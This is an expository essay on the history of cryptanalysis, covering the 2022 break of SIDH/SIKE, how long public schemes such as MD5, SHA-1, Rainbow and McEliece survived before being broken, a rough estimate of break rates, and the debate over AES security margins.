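Building the auxiliary isogeny is the difficult part. Its degree is huge, and nobody knows a quick way to construct an isogeny of arbitrary huge degree on an arbitrary curve within the same dimension. SIKE's starting curve made this easy. That curve has an extra endomorphism (a map from the curve to itself) that behaves like the number 2i, because applying it twice multiplies every point by −4. Combining it with multiplication by whole numbers u and v gives an endomorphism of degree u² + 4v². The toy example works because 37 = 1² + 4·3².

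Sutherland estimated that a degree has a suitable form with a probability of about 1/√a, or one in 15 for the smallest SIKE parameters. If the degree does not have that form, an attacker can ignore some of the published information or add steps to Bob's walk, and try again. The calculation depends only on the public parameters, so an attacker can do it once and use it against every user.

This dependence on a special curve seemed to allow a fix. In 2021, Craig Costello had suggested that SIKE could start from a random curve whose endomorphisms nobody knew. According to Robert's *Breaking SIDH in Polynomial Time*, the designers had not done this because it required either a trusted joint setup or an additional walk in each key exchange. A blog post published the day after the attack, *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022), called for a pause in deploying SIDH and said Costello's change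 might be the solution. Jao was more cautious. On NIST's mailing list, he called the attack "legitimate, and very impressive" and mentioned the change, but warned that the attack's need for a special curve might turn out to be "spurious".

He was proved right eleven days later, on 8 August, when *An attack on SIDH with arbitrary starting curve* (Maino and Martindale, 2022) presented an attack that does not require any known endomorphism. An attacker can build the auxiliary isogeny in small steps from any curve if the isogeny's degree has only small prime factors. Such degrees are rare, but the attacker can adjust the parameters to find one. De Feo showed that the attack takes subexponential time, which grows much more slowly than the time for the old search but faster than any polynomial. This greatly weakened the modified scheme, but it remained unclear whether very large parameters could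 make it secure.

Two days later, Damien Robert posted a two-page paper that did settle it. Every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, so the required degree n can be written as a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄². Robert arranged these four integers in a 4 × 4 matrix that acts on four copies of the starting curve. The matrix uses only multiplication by integers, which works on every curve, and it gives an auxiliary map of degree n. Adding four copies of Bob's curve brings the construction to eight dimensions, compared with two in Castryck and Decru's.

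Robert's attack provably runs in polynomial time for any starting curve. For parameters like SIKE's, its running time grows about as slowly as that of the key exchange itself, so larger keys would slow honest users almost as much as attackers. Computing in eight dimensions is cumbersome, and Robert recommended fewer dimensions for practical attacks. But the result ended hopes for Costello's change. The same day, Edoardo Persichetti wrote on the mailing list that he saw "no way back for SIKE", though he said he was no expert on isogenies.

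### Running times

The first version of the attack already broke every instance in the table below. The July times are for a single core and come from the original paper, as quoted by the forum user Doge Protocol (2022) in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The approximate August times come from Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*. The last column gives the times Castryck and Decru reported the following spring. The first two rows are Microsoft's challenge instances, which were deliberately small.

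| Parameter set | Target | July 2022 | August 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp182 | Challenge | 4 minutes | – | 55 seconds |
| $IKEp217 | $50,000 challenge | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 85 seconds |
| SIKEp434 | Level 1 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | Level 2 | 2 h 19 min | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | Level 3 | 8 h 15 min | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | Level 5 | 20 h 37 min | 1–2 hours | 3 h 15 min |

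Level 1 corresponds to AES with a 128-bit key and level 5 to AES with a 256-bit key, so going from level 1 to level 5 should multiply an attacker's work by about 2^128. In the July tests it multiplied the attack's running time by only 20, so no practical increase in key size could have repaired the scheme.

Castryck and Decru had written their program in Magma, an expensive closed-source system that many cryptographers cannot use. Giacomo Pope and several collaborators rewrote it for SageMath, which is free, and had an efficient version running after about 24 hours of work. Anyone with a laptop could then check the result by running the program to recover a secret key.

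Much of the later improvement came from eliminating the guesses. Maino, Martindale and colleagues showed in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that when the guess-free setup is available, the surface isogeny contains Bob's secret isogeny as one of its components. The attacker can then recover the whole walk from a single surface computation, whereas the original method needed at least one for nearly every digit. By October 2022, SIKEp434 could be broken in 22 seconds, as Castryck reported in his VaNTAGe seminar talk, *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (2022).

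### The warnings

The auxiliary points had worried researchers for years. Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti had used them to attack SIDH when one party kept the same key for many exchanges, and SIKE included a standard safeguard against that attack. In 2017, the year of the submission deadline, Christophe Petit showed that the points could also help an attacker who sees only the public keys.

Petit's idea led directly to the 2022 attack. In Petit's version, the attacker combines Bob's unknown isogeny with a known endomorphism of the starting curve, chosen so that the total degree matches the order of the published points. The attacker can then use those points to recover the combined map and extract Bob's secret from it. By Robert's account, this worked only for unbalanced parameters, where the order of the published points was greater than the square of the degree of Bob's isogeny. In SIKE,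 the order and the degree are about equal.

In 2021, Victoria de Quehen and colleagues extended the attack to a wider range of unbalanced parameters, but it still did not apply to SIKE's. *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems*, a 2022 survey, noted that the version of the problem with auxiliary points is specific to SIDH and its variants, whereas mathematicians had long studied the version without them.

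Costello's 2021 paper was titled *The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem*. A decade without serious progress on the plain problem was real evidence, but about a harder problem than the one SIKE relied on. Nobody in 2021 could have known from the published attacks that SIKE was broken, but a careful reader could have seen that its security depended on a younger, unusual problem and that attacks on this problem were improving.

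NIST continued to advance SIKE through all of this. In July 2020 it made SIKE a third-round alternate, below the seven finalists, though people often mistakenly call it a finalist. On 5 July 2022, 25 days before the attack appeared, NIST moved SIKE to the fourth round for further study.

### Success or near miss?

Several facts support the view that the process worked. NIST had passed over SIKE in its first selections and had not standardized it, so few people had to replace it. Most of its use was in experiments, including a browser trial that paired it with an older scheme. The public specification let outsiders attack SIKE, and the published code let others verify the break within days. The designers did not dispute the attack, and Jao confirmed it 14 minutes after Doge Protocol's post.

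Kani's theorem was 25 years old when SIKE was broken, and it was already 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH. SIKE had been open to attack in the contest for four years and seven months, longer than the public review before the choice in any of NIST's other three competitions. On any of those schedules, SIKE would have reached the final decision unbroken. The break also came 25 days after NIST made its first selections in SIKE's own contest.

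If NIST had chosen SIKE on 5 July, the attack would still have come before the standard was finished, since Kyber's standard took another two years. But NIST would have had to withdraw its choice within a month, and some companies might already have started building SIKE into products.

Luck also played a part. Castryck told the seminar that the approach grew out of a two-year-old idea of Decru's for building a cryptographic tool from isogenies, and that "destruction was never the intention". The attack required knowledge of both SIDH and the theory of abelian surfaces, which few cryptographers had reason to study. Maino and Martindale discovered a similar attack at almost the same time, but the two discoveries were only partly independent, because Maino had been an intern in Leuven and had worked with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project with similar underlying ideas. The timing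 is therefore only weak evidence that somebody was bound to find the attack soon. Without these researchers, SIKE might have remained unbroken for several more years.

Microsoft's prize does not seem to have made much difference. The company had offered it for about a year, for breaking an instance whose prime was half as long as SIKEp434's. A small instance shows how far better code and more computers can push known attacks, but it gives specialists in other branches of mathematics no particular reason to take an interest.

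The stronger case is therefore that the review was a near miss, even though the outcome was good. NIST's caution limited the harm, but almost five years of open competition passed before anyone applied the mathematics that broke the scheme. Reviews of other protocols should count the fields attackers have come from, as well as the years of scrutiny and the number of papers.

The break also left NIST with fewer alternatives to lattice-based KEMs. Dan Brown asked on the mailing list whether NIST should invite new KEMs. Dustin Moody replied on 11 August that the remaining candidates, all based on error-correcting codes, could still provide an alternative, and that NIST had no plans for a new call.

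### What survived

The attacks break schemes that publish the images of points under a secret isogeny of known degree. These schemes include SIDH, SIKE, and the related designs B-SIDH and Séta. The attacks do not affect the key exchange CSIDH or the signature schemes CSI-FiSh and SQIsign, because they do not publish such images. The plain isogeny problem remains unbroken, and Robert wrote that, as far as he knew, even a quantum computer would need exponential time to solve it for supersingular curves.

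SQIsign is now the most prominent isogeny scheme, and the only one among the nine candidates that NIST advanced to the third round of its second signature competition in May 2026. Its security depends on how hard it is to find all the endomorphisms of a given supersingular curve. Castryck and Decru used the endomorphisms of SIKE's starting curve, which were public, whereas a SQIsign signer keeps the endomorphisms of the public-key curve secret.

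Its main attraction is its small signatures. Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026) gives their length as 148 bytes, about a sixteenth of Dilithium's shortest, and reports that signing has become about 20 times faster. Ladd's *Use cases for small signatures and keys* (2026), posted to NIST's mailing list, gives the example of Roughtime, a protocol that lets devices without a clock learn the time securely. A Roughtime reply authenticates only 64 bits of data, and Dilithium signatures would make its packets many times larger. Demand for non-lattice schemes has also grown since CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) called for standards based on more diverse designs, in response to new AI-found results on structured lattices.

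The September specification, SQIsign (2026), calls the complexity of signing the scheme's main drawback. Signing combines several kinds of advanced mathematical object, which makes it hard to implement, especially without side channels (leaks through timing or power use). Checking a signature is simpler and much faster. According to Project Eleven, NIST wants the third round to concentrate on side channels and on further study of the underlying hardness assumption. Because SIKE was broken after eleven years, the hardness assumption deserves at least as much effort as side channels.

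Cryptographers now use the mathematics that broke SIDH to design new schemes. Robert showed that the same higher-dimensional technique can efficiently represent any isogeny over a finite field, and newer versions of SQIsign use isogenies between surfaces. Robert and Pope also helped design MIKE, an isogeny key exchange published in 2026. Its smallest public key is 80 bytes, a tenth the size of Kyber's, and its faster version computes a shared key in about 5 milliseconds at the lowest security level. MIKE's designers know the 2022 attacks well, but outsiders have had less than a year to attack the scheme.

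## How long public schemes have lasted before being broken

SIDH lasted 11 years before a practical attack, and Rainbow lasted 17. The table lists them with eight other well-known schemes. Each count starts in the year the design became public, which for the cipher RC4 was years after companies began using it.

| Scheme | Published | First serious theoretical attack | First practical break | Years to practical break |
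|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (block cipher) | 1975 | 1992 | 1994 | 19 |
| Merkle-Hellman (public-key encryption) | 1978 | 1982 | 1982 | 4 |
| McEliece (public-key encryption) | 1978 | 2026, disputed | None at current sizes | 48 so far |
| MD5 (hash function) | 1992 | 1996, on a component | 2004 | 12 |
| RC4 (stream cipher) | 1994 | 1997 | 2001 | 7 |
| SHA-1 (hash function) | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 22 |
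| SFLASH (signature) | 2001 | 2007 | 2007 | 6 |
| Rainbow (signature) | 2005 | 2020 | 2022 | 17 |
| SIDH (key exchange) | 2011 | 2022 | 2022 | 11 |
| HAWK (signature) | 2022 | 2026 | None; withdrawn | 4, unbroken in practice |

The HAWK dates come from Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published an AI-found attack.

Other choices of date are defensible. Mitsuru Matsui recovered a DES key in 1994 from 2^43 known messages, but many people date the break to 1997, when volunteers found a key by trying keys one after another. The RC4 cipher is harder to date. Ron Rivest designed it in 1987, and his company kept it secret until somebody posted the code to a mailing list in 1994. In 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found that the first Wi-Fi encryption standard used RC4 in a way that leaked the key, and another team recovered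 a key from a real network within weeks. Web encryption used RC4 differently, and it was 2015 before Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that they could decrypt a web cookie in 75 hours. Counting from the 1994 posting, RC4 lasted 7 years in Wi-Fi and 21 in web encryption.

### Two early failures

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's public key is a list of large numbers. The sender adds up the numbers at the positions where the message has a 1, and the total is the ciphertext. Finding which numbers add up to a given total is hard in general. The recipient knows an easy list, in which each number exceeds the sum of all those before it, and can use it to recover the message by working from the largest number down. The recipient disguises this list as the public one by multiplying every number by a secret multiplier and keeping the remainder after dividing by a secret modulus.

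In 1982, Shamir found an efficient way to compute a multiplier and modulus that turn the public list into an easy one. They need not be the original pair, because many others also work. Merkle paid him $100 and offered $1,000 for breaking a version that repeated the disguise several times. Ernest Brickell won the $1,000 in 1984.

SFLASH is a multivariate signature scheme like Rainbow. In 1995 Jacques Patarin broke the scheme it was based on, and SFLASH's designers, who included Patarin, withheld 11 of the 37 public polynomials to stop his attack. NESSIE, a European project that evaluated cryptographic schemes, recommended SFLASH in 2003 for low-cost smart cards. Four years later Vivien Dubois, Pierre-Alain Fouque, Shamir and Jacques Stern regenerated the missing polynomials from the remaining ones, using the same kind of difference map that Beullens later used against Rainbow. Patarin's attack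 then worked again, and after a few minutes of preparation they could forge a signature in about a second.

### MD5

Rivest published MD5 in 1992. It reduces a message to a 128-bit fingerprint by feeding it, 512 bits at a time, into a compression function that mixes each block with the result so far. With a fingerprint of that length, finding a collision should take about 2^64 operations, few enough that Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener estimated in 1994 that a $10 million machine could do it in 24 days.

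In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers made MD5's compression function give the same output from two different starting values. MD5 itself uses one fixed starting value, so the result did not directly threaten anyone using it. Hans Dobbertin came closer in 1996 by finding two different blocks that collided, but still only from a starting value he chose. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of Rivest's company, then advised against using MD5 in new applications that needed collision resistance. Many developers kept using it because nobody could show them a collision in the full function.

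In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented an MD5 collision, two different messages with the same hash. They chose a small difference between the messages, worked out how it should spread and then cancel over MD5's 64 steps, and adjusted the message bits until it did. The main part of the search took about an hour on a large IBM computer. By 2006, Vlastimil Klíma could find a collision in less than a minute on a laptop.

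In these first collisions, the two messages began identically and differed only in some random-looking bytes. A forger usually needs two documents with different beginnings, such as certificates in different names. By 2007, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger had worked out how to make such documents collide. In December 2008, they and four others used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. A commercial certificate authority signed the harmless one, and the signature was equally valid on the other, which would have let the team impersonate any secure website.

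In 2012, 16 years after Dobbertin's warning, researchers discovered that Flame, an espionage program, had used a forgery of this kind to pass as a Microsoft update. Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished collision method of their own.

### SHA-1

The NSA designed SHA-1, and NIST published it in 1995. Its fingerprint has 160 bits, so finding a collision should take 2^80 operations. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed about 2^69, which was 2,000 times fewer but still more than anyone outside a government could perform.

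In 2017, researchers at Google and at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The search took about 2^63 evaluations of SHA-1, or roughly 6,500 years on one processor plus 110 years on one graphics card. Better analysis had reduced the computation required by a factor of about 60 since 2005, and faster hardware made the remaining computation feasible.

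SHA-1's users therefore had a published estimate of the work needed to find a collision, and could plan around it. NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for most signatures by the end of 2010, but Chrome and Firefox did not stop accepting SHA-1 certificates until early 2017, weeks before the collision. MD5's users had no such estimate. A careful reader in 2003 would have known that MD5's compression function was flawed, but not whether a collision in MD5 itself was one year away or twenty.

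### McEliece and the attacks of 2026

Robert McEliece published his system in the same year as Merkle and Hellman, and attacks barely weakened it for more than four decades. The public key describes an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can correct errors. The sender encodes the message and then adds a fixed number of random errors. The code is secretly a Goppa code, whose algebraic structure lets the recipient remove the errors quickly. To anyone else it should look like a random code, for which nobody knows a fast way to remove the errors.

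An attacker on McEliece can decode as if the code were random, which cryptographers call generic decoding, or try to uncover the code's structure and with it the private key. McEliece's reputation rests mostly on the fact that generic decoding has failed to improve. Josefsson (2026), in *Classic McEliece*, calls the security level "remarkably stable" through dozens of attack papers over 45 years. The original parameters aimed at only 2^64 security, and Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters broke them in 2008 on a cluster of ordinary computers, but larger codes restored the security margin. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended the modern version, Classic McEliece, from 2020, and the standards body ISO adopted it in June 2026, according to Morton (2026), in *Post-quantum cryptography after the lattice papers*.

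Meanwhile, structural attacks had begun to improve, starting with distinguishers, which can tell a Goppa public key from a random matrix but cannot decrypt anything. Randriambololona (2024), in *The syzygy distinguisher*, described one that takes subexponential time, the first such result since McEliece was proposed in 1978. The Classic McEliece Team (2025) replied that it would need about 2^529 operations on the smallest parameter set, and that the scheme's security does not depend on public keys looking random. Hemmert and Wiemers (2025), both of BSI, estimated that their distinguisher would take less computation but was still far from practical.

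In June 2026 Briaud, Lemoine and colleagues (2026) turned a distinguisher into a heuristic key-recovery attack, but made clear that it did not break the Classic McEliece parameters. The designers replied in the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack uses only 2^610* (2026), which called the new work "simply the latest in a long line of failed attempts". The team pointed out that, instead of running a 2^610 attack, an attacker could try all 2^256 seeds from which the software generates keys, or use generic decoding, which needs about 2^150 operations. It added that the largest demonstration of the new attack had taken 64,000 seconds on a toy code that generic-decoding software from 2008 breaks in 0.17 seconds. It also recalled a 1991 paper that claimed to break McEliece in about 60 hours on a PC but had publicly demonstrated its attack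 only on a tiny code.

The criticism was fair, but the next attack came within seven weeks. *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a failed attempt to build a protocol for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. It presents a distinguisher whose running time is n^O(log n) for a code of length n, which grows far more slowly than the time for generic decoding. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) estimates that the distinguisher takes 2^114 to 2^124 operations on the standard sizes, compared with 2^151 to 2^287 for generic decoding. Ghoshal and colleagues proved that the distinguisher works in the limit of large codes, but their method for decrypting messages is heuristic, and they could not test it from start to finish on the kind of code McEliece uses.

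Within two weeks Kirill Vedenev had posted a method for getting from this distinguisher to the private key, and the dispute since then has mostly been about that step. His first version assumed that the equations it collects are independent. Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, reported experiments that contradicted this and estimated that the attack would really take more than 2^1500 operations. Vedenev then reworked the attack. His November revision, *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, 2026), states that Apon's objections no longer apply and estimates that the attack takes 2^90 to 2^101 bit operations, not counting memory access. At 10^18 bit operations a second, that would take between 39 and 80,000 years.

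*Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate of 2^127 bit operations for the smallest parameter set and 2^137 to 2^145 for the other four, with working memory of about 350 terabytes to 77 petabytes. It also leaves out the work of moving data through that memory, which could be substantial. NIST's reference levels for the five sets run from 2^143 to 2^272, so even these figures would amount to a theoretical break of every standard size. Larger keys would help little, because by Saarinen's figures the three largest sets are only about 10 bits stronger than the smallest, although their reference level is 129 bits higher.

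Nobody has recovered a standard-size McEliece key or decrypted a message protected by one. The evidence for key recovery comes from small codes, including challenges set by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. Vedenev solved TII-173, TII-249 and TII-253. Saarinen solved TII-252 in about six minutes on a laptop, using a different method found through experiments with AI. The number in each name is the bits of work in a crude search, so it greatly overstates how hard the challenge is to solve. The Classic McEliece Team had objected since 2023 that many of the challenge codes correct unusually few errors, which makes algebraic attacks much easier.

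Vedenev's cost estimate for the standard sizes therefore depends on certain systems of equations having high enough rank. His tests on small codes support this, but nobody has proved it for large ones, and according to Apon, a similar assumption failed in the first version. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Classic McEliece* that BSI advised against new deployments on 1 October, though no practical attack exists. The advice seems reasonable, because the estimated cost of the best structural attack on the smallest parameters had fallen by about 400 bits in 17 months, and an organisation choosing a scheme now may need it to last for decades.

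### Estimating a break rate

Records like the table invite a simple calculation. Let k be the number of breaks and T the total number of years for which all the schemes were open to attack. The break rate is k/T per scheme-year. If every scheme faces this same risk every year, the chance that one survives s more years is exp(−ks/T), and the chance of a break in that time is

1 − exp(−ks/T).

The table lists 8 practical breaks, and its last column adds up to 150 scheme-years, counting McEliece to 2026 and HAWK to its withdrawal. That is 8/150 = 0.053 breaks per scheme-year, or about one every 19 scheme-years. At that rate, the chance of a scheme being broken in the next 10 years would be 1 − exp(−80/150), or about 41 percent. Because 8 is a small count, the usual 95 percent interval is wide, from 21 to 65 percent.

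That interval would be valid only if the ten schemes were a random sample, but they are famous mostly because they failed. Adding five schemes without a practical break (AES, SHA-256, Keccak, and the losing AES finalists Serpent and Twofish) contributes 127 more scheme-years and lowers the 10-year risk to 25 percent. Dropping the unbroken McEliece and HAWK from the original ten instead raises the risk to 56 percent, so the choice of schemes alone can more than double the estimate.

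Averaging only completed lifetimes is also a problem because it leaves out schemes that are still unbroken. The eight broken schemes lasted 12 years on average, but McEliece has already lasted 48 years, and its final lifetime is unknown. The formula accounts for this by adding those 48 years to T without counting a break.

NIST's post-quantum competition provides a complete group of schemes, which avoids the bias toward famous failures. Some attacks on its submissions finish in seconds (Bernstein, 2025, *The McEliece cryptosystem*). The 21 breaks in the first 13 months give a rate of about 0.33 per scheme-year, assuming they came halfway through that period on average. The 12 breaks over roughly the next four years give about 0.07. These figures include theoretical breaks, so they are not directly comparable with the table's, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on any constant rate.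 New schemes are much riskier than the formula implies. An old scheme can also quickly become risky again, as SHA-1 did in 2005.

Part of that drop must come from attackers losing interest. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used an AI workflow to attack published designs and found eight that fail at parameters or claims stated by their designers. One was a commitment scheme, which should fix a hidden value so that nobody can change it later, but its commitments could be opened to any message. Each of these designs added years without a break to the record until someone examined it.

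### Calendar years or expert effort

The number of years a scheme has survived is a useful measure because anyone can check it and the scheme's promoters cannot inflate it. The effort spent attacking it is mostly hidden, since researchers rarely publish failed attacks. Time also matters apart from effort, because computers get cheaper and other fields produce mathematics that turns out to be useful for attacks, such as the theorem behind the SIDH attack.

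Even so, the effort spent attacking a scheme explains these cases better than the scheme's age does. Leading cryptographers attacked Merkle-Hellman, one of the first public-key systems, at once, and it lasted four years. Rainbow, which few people attacked for about a decade, lasted 17. MD5 became no safer in the eight years between Dobbertin's result and Wang's. RC4's seven years as a secret gave outsiders no evidence of its security, and researchers published serious weaknesses within seven years of the leak.

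McEliece is the hardest case for both age and effort as measures, since it was old and had been the subject of dozens of attack papers. But most of its reputation came from work on generic decoding. The Classic McEliece Team's June reply lists only 15 papers on algebraic attacks, the first from 2010, and the new structural attacks come from that newer line of work. SIKE's defenders had made a similar mistake when they cited a decade of work on the plain isogeny problem. Effort is the better measure if it went into the problem an attacker has to solve. Measuring it means counting the independent groups that have attacked that exact problem and checking whether the best attack stopped improving while they were still working on it.

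## Security margins in the choice of AES and SHA-3

It is easiest to tell whether attacks have stopped improving when the scheme is a block cipher or hash function, because analysts can count how many cipher rounds the best attack gets through. As a fraction, the security margin is

(total cipher rounds − cipher rounds attacked) / total cipher rounds.

Impractical attacks also count when measuring a security margin. Designers and critics in the AES competition argued over these margins for two years, and NIST then chose a cipher with one of the smallest.

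### Margins of the five finalists

In August 1999, NIST cut the AES field from 15 ciphers to five. They were MARS from IBM; RC6 from RSA Laboratories; Rijndael by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen; Serpent by Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen; and Twofish by a team that included Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. The final report by NIST's selection team, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), lists the attacks known by 2000. Each row of the table uses the attack that reached the most rounds. Rijndael has three rows because its number of rounds depends on the key size.

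The last column converts the "safety factors" (σ) in *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, 2000) to margins, using the formula 1 − 1/σ. The safety factor is the total number of rounds divided by the number of rounds attacked.

| Finalist | Total rounds | Rounds attacked, per NIST | Margin | Margin by the Twofish team's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
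| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 72% | 72% |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 63% | 63% |
| MARS | 16 core, 32 in all | 11 core, or 21 in all | 31% or 34% | 47% |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 7 | 30% | 10% |
| Rijndael, 192-bit key | 12 | 7 | 42% | 25% |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 | 36% | 36% |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | 25% | 15% |

Rijndael's 10 percent margin comes from comparing a 9-round attack that works only on 256-bit keys with the 10-round version for 128-bit keys. The Twofish team said it treated every cipher this way because it had too little data on attacks against shorter keys. For RC6, the team counted a statistical flaw that reaches 17 rounds but affects only one key in 2^80.

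The margin of MARS depends on how its rounds are counted, because it wraps 16 keyed core rounds in 16 simpler mixing rounds that use no key. If the mixing rounds together count as two, the margin is 61 percent. NIST called the margin of MARS "high" however the rounds were counted and Rijndael's "adequate", although the lowest figure for MARS is almost the same as Rijndael's. Rounds also differ between ciphers, since one round of Serpent or Rijndael changes the whole block, while Twofish, RC6 and MARS need at least two.

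A cipher can also score well on this measure because few people have studied it. Nobody outside the Twofish team had published an attack on a version of Twofish changed only by removing rounds. The team argued that people had tried and found nothing worth publishing, and it could point to Knudsen, who announced an attack and retracted it two days later. But critics complained that Twofish was too complicated to analyze properly in the time available. For reasons like these, Nechvatal and colleagues declined to rank the finalists by one number and called any estimate of their security "largely guesswork".

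### The argument over Rijndael

Serpent's designers believed that 16 rounds would block every attack they knew. *The Case for Serpent* (Anderson, Biham and Knudsen, 2000) explains that they used 32 because the standard might have to protect secrets for a century. They also worried about public trust. Many people had concluded that DES was broken, even though the best attacks on it required more data than any real opponent was likely to collect. The designers thought a theoretical attack on a 16-round Serpent was unlikely, but feared that one might appear in perhaps 50 years and damage trust in the same way. They saw a similar risk for the other finalists.

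Schneier and colleagues wanted Rijndael to have at least 18 rounds, twice as many as anyone could attack. That would have made the 128-bit version 80 percent slower, and matching Twofish's margin would have taken 24 rounds. Knudsen had proposed the rule that a cipher should have twice as many rounds as can be attacked, a margin of 50 percent. He and Schneier's Twofish team both had ciphers competing with Rijndael, though anyone could check their round counts.

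Rijndael's regular structure was the other worry. Daemen and Rijmen had themselves described the Square attack, which exploits the fact that Rijndael handles data in whole bytes. The attacker asks for encryptions of 256 messages that are identical except in one byte, which takes every possible value. After three rounds, XORing the 256 values at any byte position (adding them bit by bit without carrying) always gives zero. Against a four-round version, the attacker guesses one byte of the last round's key, undoes that round for one position and checks whether the values still XOR to zero. A wrong guess passes about once in 256 times, so two batches, or 2^9 messages, are usually enough to identify the correct key byte. Each extra round means guessing more key bytes at once, and the original attack needed 2^40 operations for five rounds and 2^72 for six.

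Another concern was the S-box, the table Rijndael uses to replace each byte with another. Its algebraic formula has only nine terms, far fewer than a random table's would. One commenter suggested that if the formula for five rounds had only about a million terms, an attacker with two million known messages could break the cipher by solving linear equations. Nobody had worked out how fast the formula grew with each round. The rival teams disagreed about whether simplicity was a fault. The Twofish team thought the simplest ciphers were often the easiest to break, whereas Serpent's designers pointed out that DES had looked so complicated that almost nobody seriously attacked it until the late 1980s.

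Rijndael won anyway, mainly because it was fast almost everywhere and needed little memory. On one 32-bit smart-card processor, Rijndael took 7,086 clock cycles to encrypt a block, Serpent 15,687 and Twofish 19,274. With a defense that hides the card's power use from an eavesdropper, Rijndael took 13,867 cycles and its nearest rival 36,694. Serpent was excellent in dedicated hardware but generally the slowest finalist in software. Cryptographers at the last AES conference had given Rijndael 86 votes, Serpent 59 and Twofish 31, according to Anderson, Biham and Knudsen in *A Candidate Block Cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard*.

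NIST could have accepted both arguments by choosing Rijndael and adding rounds. Encryption time is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, so an 18-round Rijndael would have needed about 12,800 cycles on that smart card and still been faster than Serpent. NIST gave mostly procedural reasons for not adding rounds. People disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers, some designs did not specify how to generate keys for extra rounds, and testers would have had to repeat much of their speed testing. Daemen and Rijmen had also declined to add rounds when they had the chance, saying that they considered the margin sufficient, but neither this nor the procedural reasons answered the critics' point about security.

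Some of those critics were less alarmed than they sounded. Two days after the announcement, Kelsey (2000) replied to a mailing-list claim that Rijndael was one of the weakest candidates. He wrote that he had no idea how to find even a theoretical break, and that he expected people to know more about Rijndael's security in five years than about any cipher before it. Schneier predicted a theoretical attack within five years but did not believe anyone would ever read Rijndael traffic.

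### Attacks on AES since 2000

The first claimed break was algebraic. In 2002, Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk observed that an attacker who knows a message and its encryption can describe the AES key with a large, sparse system of quadratic equations. Their method, XSL, creates new equations by multiplying these by selected terms, then treats every product of unknowns as a separate unknown. If this yields enough independent equations, ordinary linear algebra solves the system. Extra rounds would have given little protection, because they only make the system larger. Courtois and Pieprzyk estimated that the published version was slower than trying every key for Rijndael but marginally faster for Serpent with 256-bit keys, even though Serpent had the largest security margin of the five finalists.

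The estimates relied on an assumption about how many of the new equations were redundant, similar to the one that failed in Vedenev's first attack on McEliece. Courtois and Pieprzyk later toned down their claims, and Cid and Leurent (2005) found strong evidence that XSL does not solve the AES equations efficiently.

The related-key attacks of 2009 were sounder. They assume an attacker who sees data encrypted under four secret keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen. Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich attacked all 14 rounds of AES-256 and all 12 of AES-192 this way, which left no security margin against such an attacker. The weakness is in the key schedule, which expands the key into a separate key for each round and spreads some changes too slowly. Commenters had criticized the key schedule in 2000, and the 9-round attack in the table was already a related-key attack. According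 to *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019), the attack on AES-256 takes 2^99.5 operations and as much data, and the one on AES-192 takes 2^176 operations.

The related-key attacks make AES-256 weaker in theory than AES-128, to which they do not apply. They make no difference in normal use, because software picks each key at random and no outsider controls how one key relates to another. But a designer who derives keys by making small changes to a master key, or who builds a hash function out of AES, has to take them seriously. Schneier responded in 2009 by recommending 16, 20 and 28 rounds for 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys, but NIST kept the existing 10, 12 and 14.

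In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the biclique attack, which works against full AES with a single ordinary key. It still tests every key, but sorts the keys into groups that share intermediate results, so each test repeats only part of the encryption. By Aumasson's figures, this reduces the work for AES-128 from 2^128 to about 2^126.2 operations, a factor of 3.5. A government with a million fast machines would still need about 3 trillion years. The attack would also need 2^88 encrypted blocks, and Aumasson argues that it would actually take more effort than trying every key.

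Under the strict definition, AES-128 has had no margin since 2011. Cryptanalysts still put its margin at 3 rounds out of 10 because later work extended the technique behind the 2011 attack to every cipher built from repeated rounds, so the attack reveals no weakness specific to AES. Other attacks break no more rounds than they did in 2000. The table compares early attacks on AES-128 from NIST's selection report with the best ones that Fluri and colleagues list.

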